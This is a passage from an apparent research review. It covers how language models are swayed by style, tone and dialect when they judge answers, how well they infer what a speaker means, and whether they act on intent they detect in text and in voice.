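Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, which narrowed the gap on about half of the traits and widened it on others. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), assigning the model a role in the prompt cut the difference between dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 points on a ten-point bias scale for Claude Haiku but didn't work for Llama 3.2. Asking Llama 3.2 to reason step by step made its bias worse.

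### Models as judges of quality

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers can test such a judge by pairing a plain correct answer with a wrong one that sounds better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses the question of what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer claims that the phone dies and cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al."

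Formatting has one of the largest effects. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the smallest of those differences could be chance, but the largest could not. GPT-4o was close to neutral in the full test. The order of the answers, a concern in earlier research, hardly mattered.

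*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as models. It also notes that model judges and reward models favour longer answers. Because confident or well-referenced answers are often longer, a test for bias towards confidence or references can accidentally measure bias towards length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore limits the difference in length when it tests the effect of features such as a confident tone.

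A judge can rely on a superficial cue and still do well on a benchmark if the cue is usually right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that compare answers to questions about images and tend to pick whichever answer looks more informative. That cue was misleading in 32% of the original examples, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the cue was misleading half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. Style and role tags are also usually reliable cues in ordinary chats, so a model can depend on them and still do well there.

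Telling a judge to ignore style may not be enough. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, and then made three altered versions of each. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to mark every answer out of ten, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. The essays still lost marks:

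| Change to the essay | Average marks lost, Llama | Average marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Maths and programming answers lost almost no marks. A student could write "boom x = 4" and still get full marks. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as marking becomes more subjective. This is plausible, but two other things may contribute. The models gave nearly all the maths answers close to full marks, so there was little variation to detect. Also, rewording doesn't change the answer to an equation, but an essay's argument depends partly on its exact words, so turning a careful essay into slang may have weakened the argument itself.

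Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried harder to rule this out in *Style over Substance?*, a larger experiment on peer review. They took 504 papers submitted to an AI conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four styles: native, non-native, confident and hesitant. All the versions had to be grammatical and keep the original scientific content. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed them. Confident writing had a strong and consistent advantage over hesitant writing. The difference between native and non-native writing was much smaller and varied by model. This result is more encouraging for non-native authors than that of the essay study, perhaps because these rewrites contained no mistakes.

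The hesitant papers, however, differed from the originals in hedging far more than the confident ones did. The originals contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8, and the hesitant versions 13.6. The reviewers may have been penalizing excessive doubt more than rewarding confidence.

The content may also have changed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence from their own introduction. In the original, they vary a paper's style "while preserving" its content, and in the hesitant version they do so "while seeking to preserve" it. This change drops the claim that they succeeded, which gives a reviewer a reason to trust the sentence a little less. The hesitant papers scored 0.998 out of 1 against the originals on a standard similarity measure, so the measure is evidently not sensitive to changes of this kind. On a separate check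 of factual consistency they scored 0.895, the lowest of the four styles, and still only 0.935 after the researchers removed the hedges and other markers of confidence. The reviewers probably did overreact to tone, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

Judges also respond to styles that are harder to name. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) compared letters by eleven AI writers and found that evaluators preferred some writers regardless of how good the candidate was. Each writer had stable habits. For example, the Gemini models used fewer, longer paragraphs than GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All the letters were almost equally positive in tone, so enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the preference.

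### Weighing evidence from the web

One older experiment suggests the opposite. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages supporting each answer. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded which answer it chose. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model agreed with it. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, and showed each pair in both orders.

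The researchers then had another model edit the passages. Some edits added features that people associate with credibility, such as scientific references or an objective tone. Others made the passage more obviously relevant to the question. The baseline was the passage with "Thanks for reading!" added to the end. Compared with this baseline, the style edits had no effect or made the passage slightly less convincing. Adding an opening sentence about which question the text addressed raised the passage's win rate substantially.

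This is good evidence that style doesn't always dominate, but it doesn't show that the models weighed the substance. An opening line that repeats the question adds no evidence about aspartame, so relevance was partly a surface cue too. Ignoring the references may even have been sensible, because a model had added them on request. Similarity to the question also predicted win rates poorly for GPT-4, the strongest model in the test. These models date from 2023, so newer ones may behave differently.

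A difference in task may explain why these results conflict with the research on model judges. Judges choose the better answer, while the models in this experiment only answered a question. When Wan and colleagues asked models directly how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little relation to which passages the models' answers followed. A model that gives an essay a lower score for its slang might therefore still base its answer on a slangy web page if the page closely matches the question.

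## How well models infer what a speaker means

Tone is legitimate evidence of what a speaker means, although it is a distraction when a model marks an essay. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) is an early study that used multiple-choice questions to compare how well people and models infer a speaker's meaning. In one question, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The possible answers are that he doesn't want to listen to the quarrel, that he enjoys it, that the air conditioning is a relief, and that he has just remembered his wife's birthday.

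The questions covered white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes, replies that break one of Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences make a coherent story. The smallest models did no better than guessing. The largest, including text-davinci-002 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, beat chance on nearly everything and sometimes came close to the 374 people in the comparison. They were weakest on jokes, irony and broken maxims; text-davinci-002 chose people's preferred punchline only 55% of the time. Like people, the best models usually erred by taking the speaker literally, and they seldom chose an answer that merely shared words with the story.

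Hu and colleagues then deleted the stories, leaving only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, followed by white lies and broken maxims, in people and models alike. Without the fighting children, the father might well be sincere, so the models must have been using the story. But shuffling the sentences or words of the stories did surprisingly little harm to the models, except on metaphor. A model may only need to notice that "fighting" appears near "pleasant", without working out who is fighting or who has to listen. (People could perhaps guess the father's meaning from the jumble too, but nobody tested them on it.)

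The researchers offer two explanations for their results. Models may infer speakers' goals, because text is full of people's beliefs and desires, and predicting it well may require some representation of them. Or models may have learned which meanings usually go with which wordings. If that is enough to do well, some human understanding might work the same way. High scores on ordinary questions fit both explanations. A test that distinguishes them has to use questions where the usual link between wording and goal doesn't hold. It also has to rule out correct answers that come from memorized questions, telltale words or a goal stated in the prompt.

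### The same questions in 2026

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave almost the same set of questions to eight newer models, and added questions based on dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. These are the percentages that four of the models got right in English:

| Model | Indirect requests | Irony | Irony, sitcom | Broken maxims | Broken maxims, sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
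| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 97 | 95 | 98 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 77 | 50 | 73 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 65 | 48 | 75 | 47 |

The researchers turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered these scores. Even so, Gemini answered nearly all of the original questions correctly.

However, those questions had been public for years, and Gemini may have seen them in training. The Chinese version provides a partial check, because Cao and colleagues wrote it for this benchmark, changing names, places and idioms where necessary. Gemini averaged 95% on it, compared with 97% in English, so it can't have been relying on the exact wording, though it could still have remembered the situations.

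The sitcom scripts are public too, but the researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes. The correct answer for each joke was the show's original punchline, so a model that remembered the script should have done especially well on the jokes. Gemini did worst on them, at 78%, after getting every joke right in the original set. Recall therefore probably explains little of its sitcom score. The sitcom material may also be harder, so the drop doesn't show that Gemini had memorised the older questions.

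### Right answers without the message

A more direct check is to test models with and without the speaker's remark. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) did this with 271 implicatures, asking models whether each implied statement was true. For example, one speaker says "Some places nail them for tax", which implies that not all places do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every "some, but not all" item right without the remark. "Not all places do this" is likely to be true of almost anything, so a correct answer on these items isn't evidence that a model understood the speaker.

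Models also made moderately strong predictions about the short dialogues that researchers had written for earlier tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking did best on these, with 81% correct when given the whole exchange, compared with 91% for people. On recorded telephone conversations, Llama 3.3 70B scored 60% and people scored 78%, while every other model scored below chance (50%).

The gap between models and people on telephone conversations is probably smaller than it looks. The correct answer was always that the implied statement was true, so a model that answers "false" to anything a speaker only hints at would score badly even if it detected every hint. For instance, when a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", the model has to answer that the family plays golf near home. People instead rated how likely each statement was, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if the average rating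 was above zero after adjusting for each person's own average. Half of the items used to calculate that personal average included a follow-up in which the speaker took the hint back, which made the other statements look more likely by comparison.

The follow-ups test whether a model notices when a hint no longer applies. Suppose Bo asks Aya whether she needs any help, and she answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo will take this as a suggestion. If Aya adds that Cai must have done it by now, the suggestion no longer applies. A model that only matched words to their usual meanings might miss this, because the words that conveyed the suggestion are still there. On the telephone conversations, Qwen 3 32B Thinking became less confident after 84% of such follow-ups, compared with 92% for people. It caught the original hint and then adjusted in only 40% of cases, compared with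 72% for people, so missing the hint was the bigger problem.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than changing them. GPT-5.4 kept its answer after 96% of irrelevant remarks, but moved in the right direction after only 32% each of the remarks that supported the hint and those that cancelled it. The method may explain part of this gap. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking it each question ten times. If it answered "true" all ten times at the start, no supporting remark could raise the estimate, and a modest loss of confidence might not show up in ten more answers.

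Telltale words cause a similar problem in irony tests. *PragMatch* (2026) reports that when experimenters added "Yeah, right." to picture captions, three models that process both images and text called the captions sarcastic and cited the tone of the added phrase. This shortcut is sensible, since someone who writes "The weather is nice. Yeah, right." is nearly always being sarcastic. But a test that includes the phrase can't show whether a model would have understood the speaker from the situation.

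### The same words in different situations

The best experiments for testing whether a model uses context to infer what a speaker means keep the words the same and change the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with everyday questions. A father who asks "Have you done your homework?" while his daughter is playing a video game is scolding her, but a panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is closer to confessing that she hasn't done hers. The model reads the question and one context, then chooses among five meanings. The wrong options are meanings the question would have in other contexts, so a model that had learned only one usual meaning per question would choose the same answer in every context.

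On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while people averaged 88%. Guessing would score 20%, so the models were clearly using the context, though less successfully than people.

This comparison also favours people. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, and took the majority's answer as correct, so the human average could hardly have been much below 80%. They also chose many of the hard items because people had disagreed with the answer intended by GPT-4o, which wrote the contexts. This selects against readings that a model is likely to produce. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

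Older models took people too literally, but many of the errors here came from reading too much into what people said. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. Models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks "with a sheepish expression" for the volume to be turned down, and a model took this as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. The question's wording doesn't reveal the speaker's intent in these items, but a word like "confidently" or "sheepish" in the context can. Models seem to have given such words too much weight. A stricter version would describe only what people do, not how they do it.

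In *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, Mühlenbernd (2026) used the same kind of design to test impressions of a speaker. In one example, Jamie says that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", either to an insurance agent after a theft or to a friend who is thinking of buying one. In an earlier experiment, 371 people read dialogues like this and rated the speaker on traits such as competence and helpfulness. They rated precise speakers as more competent, and the difference was larger when precision mattered, as in an insurance claim. The results included ten reliable effects of this sort.

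GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the direction of all ten right. To find out whether they also got the size right, Mühlenbernd calculated a ratio for each effect:

$$\mathrm{ESR} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{model}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{people}}|}$$

For a simple effect, $\Delta$ is the average rating of precise speakers minus that of approximate ones. For an effect of context, it is the difference between that gap in the two situations. If precision raises people's ratings of competence by half a point and a model's by a point and a half, the ratio is 3. The overall measure of error is the average distance of the ten ratios from 1, so 0 is perfect:

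| Instructions to the model | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people received | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| With a worked example about alternative wordings | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Consider what the speaker may know and want | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both additions | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Gemini's effects were often two or three times as large as people's. A model might exaggerate like this if it had learned a stereotype, such as that competent people give insurers exact figures. The experiment is evidence against the idea that models attach a fixed impression to the word "about", but it doesn't rule out a learned association between a wording and a type of situation. It's hard to see how any test with such familiar situations could.

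### Prompts that borrow from the theory

The last three rows of the table show whether theories of human communication can improve a model's judgements. The added instructions correspond to two parts of an account that goes back to Grice, in which listeners consider what else the speaker could have said and what the speaker knows and wants. Asking about the speaker's knowledge and motives helped both models that exaggerated, but the worked example about alternatives made them worse.

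The instruction about motives also included directions not to assume a single motive and to give "a balanced social evaluation". A model that exaggerates will probably do so less when asked to be balanced. A control prompt containing only the request for balance would show whether thinking about the speaker had any further effect.

Arai and Ren found that instructions helped small models most. One prompt led the model step by step from the literal question to the evidence in the context and then to the speaker's intent. Others told it to avoid hostile readings or to stay close to what the context supports. These prompts raised GPT-5-nano's score on the full set from 41% to as much as 73% and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%, but made little or no difference to larger models. The step-by-step prompt produced the largest gain. The success of the warning against hostile readings is less surprising,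 because it targeted an error Arai and Ren had already seen in the same data.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, asking models to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of their errors that were literal readings, while a general request to reason step by step slightly increased it. This is some evidence that the content of the instruction matters, not just the extra text the model writes before answering.

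### Polite replies and stated goals

In the tests so far, models interpret someone else's words. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked whether models can also choose words to suit a goal. They reused the scenarios about poems and other performances from Yoon and colleagues' 2020 experiment. When models chose from the same eight phrases that people had been given, the correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and barely 0.1 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

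Llama-3.3-70B, like people, preferred "wasn't terrible" for a bad performance when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. But models sometimes softened the verdict even when the speaker wanted only to be informative. They also tended to pick one phrase nearly every time, while people's choices varied more.

Zhao and Hawkins then had 156 people and three models write their own replies. *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, the conference version of this work, includes a few of them. One person, asked to be honest and kind about a poem that deserved no hearts, wrote "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A model praised the writer's effort and potential, then said that the rhythm and flow needed work.

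Another 156 people compared the replies. In the test of goals, they saw a scenario and two replies, one written for the stated goal and the other for the same performance but a different goal. They preferred the matching reply 65.9% of the time when people had written the replies and 75.0% of the time when models had, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The models' lead may come partly from how Zhao and Hawkins made the pairs. Each person wrote about four different stories, so two human replies to the same story came from different people with different habits. Both model replies in a pair came from the same model, which made the effect of the goal easier to see. Model replies were also easier than human replies to sort by goal using an automatic measure of meaning, which Zhao and Hawkins take as a sign of more stereotyped strategies. A stereotyped reply could make its goal more obvious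 without achieving it any better.

More importantly, the models didn't have to infer the goal, because the prompts stated it. One prompt, for example, says that John wants his feedback to be accurate and useful, whether or not Bob enjoys hearing it. Success shows that a model has learned how informative or kind feedback is usually worded. That is a real skill, but the "usual wording" reading predicts it. A test of inference would withhold the goal and ask the model to work it out from John's reply and his true opinion, as Yoon and colleagues asked people to do in 2016.

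Evaluators also preferred the models' replies over people's 66% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the evaluators sometimes ignored the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. This is less of a problem for the test of goals, because someone who always chose the nicer reply would often be wrong when the speaker wanted to be informative.

As the performance got better, people's politeness relied less on hedging and more on compliments and other signs of warmth, but models kept hedging even when the performance was good. A listener who considers why a speaker chose those words might take hedged praise as doubt and conclude that the poem was worse than the model judged it to be.

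#### What models do without a stated goal

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, told language models how many stars a speaker would give a cake or a poem, but not the speaker's goal, and asked what the speaker would say. They then fitted the weights in Yoon and colleagues' polite-speech model to the answers. One weight, $\phi$, is the balance between informing and being kind that the speaker wants to project, where 1 means only informing. For people, the best-fitting value was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind.

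Models that reasoned before answering had values about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, which means they projected more concern for information. The reasoning may not have caused this difference, because the comparison was between different models. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used for no reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for low and medium reasoning. Going from low to medium effort made no detectable difference, which suggests that other changes between the models may have mattered more.

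Murthy and colleagues also tracked two small open models through further training on human or AI preferences. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The choice of original model seemed to matter more than the preference data or training method.

Weights like these are a useful summary of a model's choices, but they don't show that the model weighs one goal against another. The fitting procedure would also return weights for a system that had only learned which phrase goes with which number of stars. A more convincing test would be to fit the weights in one setting and use them to predict choices in another. In anonymous feedback, for example, the speaker has no image to protect, so a model that weighs the speaker's image against other goals should choose differently.

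### Judging a reply and producing one

Most of these comparisons put the model in the listener's position. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) gave models both roles on the same items to test whether success as a listener carries over to speaking. If someone asks how old the current king of France is, a good speaker points out that France has no king, and a good listener recognises that this is a better answer than "forty-five". Many of the 14 models did better as listeners, especially the smaller ones.

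Part of that advantage comes from the set-up. In the task about false assumptions, the listener's prompt spelled out the false assumption, but the speaker had to find it. Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers to one set of questions. As a listener, it agreed with human annotators just over 30% of the time, about what guessing among the three labels would achieve.

The strongest models reversed the pattern on a German task about small words. The task used contrasts like the English one between "the sun" and "a sun", where speakers say "the" because "a" suggests that there might be others. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, but were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate when judging whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Language models learn to do something close to choosing the usual word in training, so perfect scores here may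 require very little reasoning about the listener.

Judging an item correctly and handling it correctly didn't always go together. On one set of false assumptions, GPT-4o correctly handled 97% of the items it had judged correctly and 3% of those it hadn't. On the small words, it was right on 64% of the items it had judged correctly and on all of the rest. Some of the worst results had nothing to do with understanding. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a listener on a logic task because the researchers' software could read only 5% of its answers. Still, a high score on multiple-choice questions about what people mean is weak evidence that a model will reply appropriately to them.

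### What the speaker knows and wants

Hu and colleagues didn't design their questions to require perspective-taking, but they cite earlier work on false-belief tests, in which a character believes something that the reader knows to be untrue. Models passed some of these tests and failed others, and small changes to classic versions could cause errors. This suggests that the models had partly learned the familiar stories, but those models are now several generations old.

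Models can also judge motives differently from people when the events are the same. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found that models attributed more duty and concern for others to a whistleblower than people did, and less self-interest and intent to harm. This looks like the opposite of the hostile readings in Arai and Ren's test. Both results may arise because models rely on the associations of prominent words. Whistleblowers are often heroes in stories, while a sibling who asks something "confidently" may sound smug.

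A human experiment suggests a better way to test for perspective-taking. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes how Grodner and Sedivy tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally look at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short one, which suggests that they expect "tall" to mark a contrast. The researchers told some listeners that the speaker had an impairment affecting language, and this speaker also mislabelled objects and kept giving redundant descriptions. Those listeners did not show the usual effect, apparently because they no longer assumed that the speaker had chosen the word for a reason.

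The words and the cups were the same in both conditions, so the usual meaning of "tall" can't explain the difference. An equivalent test for a model would keep the request fixed and vary only the speaker's earlier behaviour. The prompt should show the speaker calling a fork a spoon and a lone cup "the tall cup", without stating that the speaker is unreliable, since that would be another telltale word. The test would then measure how much the model infers from "tall" the next time the speaker uses it.

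## Recognising intent or tone without acting on it

A model can detect what someone wants and still respond with something else. Suppose a person tells a chatbot about building their first birdhouse, and the chatbot suggests improvements. It may have missed that the person wanted to share their pride, or it may have detected this and offered advice anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers also have to examine the model's hidden states to tell them apart.

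### Showing someone a birdhouse

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used messages from people who had just finished making something. Every message ended with a line such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening showed what the sender wanted. Someone who wanted recognition might begin "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," and someone who wanted criticism might begin "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Kwon wrote eight openings for each wish and combined them with 60 objects to make 120 messages.

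The main test used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Kwon recorded its hidden state just before it replied and trained a probe to tell the two wishes apart. Words like "proud" and "blunt" could have revealed the wish, so Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth, which was worded differently. A classifier based only on word counts scored 48% on this test, no better than guessing. The probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. In a version that didn't control for telltale words, it scored 100% even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main test therefore suggests that the model identifies the wish over several layers.

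Word counts are a weak baseline, though. A classifier that took into account which words have similar meanings might also have worked on new openings, but Kwon doesn't compare the probe with one.

The probe could also have been detecting whether the sender asked for anything, since people who want criticism tend to say so. Kwon checked this with openings in which both groups made a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me". Across four models, the probe still scored 90% to 100%, compared with 69% for word counts.

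Understanding someone who says "be blunt" takes little inference. In a harder version, the sender never stated a wish but mentioned what the object was for. A birthday present for the sender's mother suggested a wish for appreciation, while a piece for a portfolio suggested a wish for scrutiny. The probe scored 87% to 95% across six models at telling the two wishes apart, compared with 65% for word counts.

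Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have been measuring warmth. To test this, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both wishes, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. Guessing would score 50%, and the probe scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B. This is fairly good evidence that the probe detects more than warmth in the Qwen model, but weak evidence that it does in the Llama model.

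### What the models did with the wish

Although the probe could identify the sender's wish every time, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish for recognition only 65% of the time. In its other replies it offered feedback that the sender hadn't asked for. Kwon then steered the model along a direction that separates the two wishes, which raised the figure to 98%. The probe identified the stated wish perfectly in all six models, but only the first three in this table had much room for improvement:

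| Model | Honoured the wish for recognition | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The users' wishes clearly affected the first three models' replies, but not enough. These models offered feedback to roughly 35% to 43% of the people who wanted recognition, and to 68% to 80% of those who wanted criticism, so Kwon's description of them as discarding the intent is a little strong. Some of the unwanted offers were also understandable, because the messages mentioned something without including it. One reply began "I'd love to read your short story and provide feedback", which is a natural reply to someone who has forgotten to attach the story.

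It is less clear what the steering did. On the two smaller Qwen models, the same steering also cut how often people who had *asked* for feedback got it, from 77% to 7% on one and from 80% to 12% on the other. A model that gives almost nobody feedback will satisfy nearly every wish for recognition, whether or not it uses its information about the sender. Kwon argues that the direction doesn't simply turn feedback on or off, because it is almost at right angles to a direction fitted to whether the replies contained feedback. This is weak evidence, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles.

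Random directions also nearly matched the effect. Kwon pushed Qwen2.5-3B towards each wish on 24 messages and compared how many replies contained feedback. The counts differed by 14 replies with the learned direction and by 13 with the best of 48 random directions. The effect also faded in longer replies. Of the 24 replies steered towards recognition, 3 contained feedback when the model could write only 45 tokens, and 17 did when it could write 100.

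Explicitly telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as steering, raising its score from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the score to 45%, perhaps because the model took it as encouragement to help. Prompts about a speaker's motives had improved models' judgements in some earlier comprehension tests, but evidently a model that judges motives better won't necessarily reply better.

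All six models are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, honoured the wish 78% of the time. Kwon worked alone and wrote the messages, nearly all of them from templates. A probe trained on the templates also correctly classified 23 messages that sounded more natural, but Kwon wrote those too. When the contrast was between people who wanted support and people who wanted a solution, the probe scored 71% to 86%, and steering worked no better than steering in random directions. The experiment is good evidence that these models represent what such a sender wants, but the evidence that they fail to act on it comes mainly from three small models and one kind of wish.

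These models seem to have had a tendency to offer help, which sometimes outweighed both the tone and the purpose of the message. Their mistake doesn't fit the idea that models go by style, because a model that simply responded to a proud, personal tone would have congratulated the sender.

### Frustration in the words and in the voice

Tone in text depends almost entirely on words and punctuation, so it is hard to change the tone without changing the wording. This is much easier in speech. Some voice assistants first transcribe speech, which discards the sound of the voice, but audio models process the recording itself.

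Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, gave eight voice-native models 353 tasks, including maths problems and science questions. They recorded each task four times with the same synthetic speaker, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. In the frustrated wording of one maths problem, for example, the speaker asks whether the assistant can "just actually read this carefully". The models did the tasks and, in a separate run, labelled the tone of voice as neutral or frustrated, with instructions to ignore the words.

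Ten people labelled 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks under similar instructions. This table shows how often people and models called the same excerpts frustrated:

| Wording | Voice | People | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 25% | 0–4% |
| Neutral | Frustrated | 56% | 0–2% |
| Frustrated | Neutral | 38% | 42–62% |
| Frustrated | Frustrated | 63% | 48–66% |

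The models' labels depended almost entirely on the wording, which they had been told to ignore. When the voice was neutral, the wording shifted people's labels by only 13 percentage points, compared with 42 to 60 for the models. A frustrated voice shifted people's labels by 31 points when the wording was neutral, but had no effect on the models' labels.

This complicates the claim that models follow tone, because most of the evidence for that claim comes from text. These models followed irritable wording even when told not to, but they mostly missed a person's tone of voice.

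Most of the models can detect strong emotion, however. When actors spoke neutral sentences in a very angry voice, seven of the eight models labelled 73% to 100% of the recordings as frustrated. The frustration in the main experiment was much milder, and people judged only 65% of the neutrally worded excerpts correctly. That speech was also synthetic and came from a single generator, so the models might do better or worse with real callers.

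Luo and colleagues also measured whether frustration changed the answers. The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy for seven of the models. MiMo-V2.6-Flash became 7.7 points more accurate, although it almost never labelled the voice as frustrated, so a voice can change a model's answers without changing how the model labels it. Frustrated wording changed accuracy by less than four points in either direction. In the tasks with longer written answers, neither the voice nor the wording detectably changed the length of the replies or how often they contained phrases such as "sorry" or "I understand".

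Not all of this is a failure, since an irritated person and a calm one should get the same answer to a maths problem. Luo and colleagues call the stable accuracy under frustrated wording genuine robustness, because the models detected the frustration and still did the task equally well. They don't credit the models with robustness for ignoring the frustrated voice, because a model that hasn't detected frustration isn't resisting its influence.

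### Losing the voice on the way to the answer

The two open models did carry some information about tone of voice internally. A probe applied to the middle of the part of each model that processes sound could tell the frustrated version of a neutrally worded recording from the calm one 67% of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni and 69% for MiMo-Audio, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy fell to 61% and 54%, respectively, at the point where each model produces its answer.

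The probe's early figures may reflect little more than acoustic differences already in the recording. A classifier that used only 18 basic measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch, also scored 67%.

Acted speech produces a larger gap. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. Probes on the best layers of the models' audio encoders identified the style with 82% to 85% accuracy. When the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers matched the style 20%, 23% and 54% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the probes were trained on the seven labels while the models had to answer in their own words. A model could reasonably describe the tone of a carefully enunciated sentence as neutral, for example.

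To find out what the models' answers did depend on, the researchers calculated

$$\frac{\mathrm{NMI}(t,x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(t,x)+\mathrm{NMI}(t,e)}$$

Here $t$ is the tone the model reports, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the speaking style. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well one of these predicts another. The result is near 1 when the words determine the reported tone and near 0 when the delivery does. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98 and another model, Chroma, scored 0.84. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

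Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 0.27. It recognised 94% of the whispers and 85% of the laughing recordings, so audio models don't always give words priority over speaking style. The recordings contained many more sentences than styles, which pushes every score towards 1, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the same model labelled none of the 353 neutrally worded, frustrated recordings as frustrated, so it can evidently follow an obvious vocal cue but miss a subtle one.

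Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguish three ways for an audio model to go wrong. It may lose the cue while processing the sound, represent the cue as the wrong thing, or represent it correctly and not use it enough. To identify the third kind, they compared the model's answers from a transcript alone ($T$), from the recording ($A$), and from a transcript with a written description of the tone ($R$):

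$$\text{share of the cue used} = \frac{A-T}{R-T}$$

Suppose a model recognises 20% of spoken questions from the transcript, 40% from the recording, and 80% when it is told in a note that the speaker's voice made the sentence a question. The recording adds 20 percentage points and the note adds 60, so the model has used a third of what the speaker's voice could contribute.

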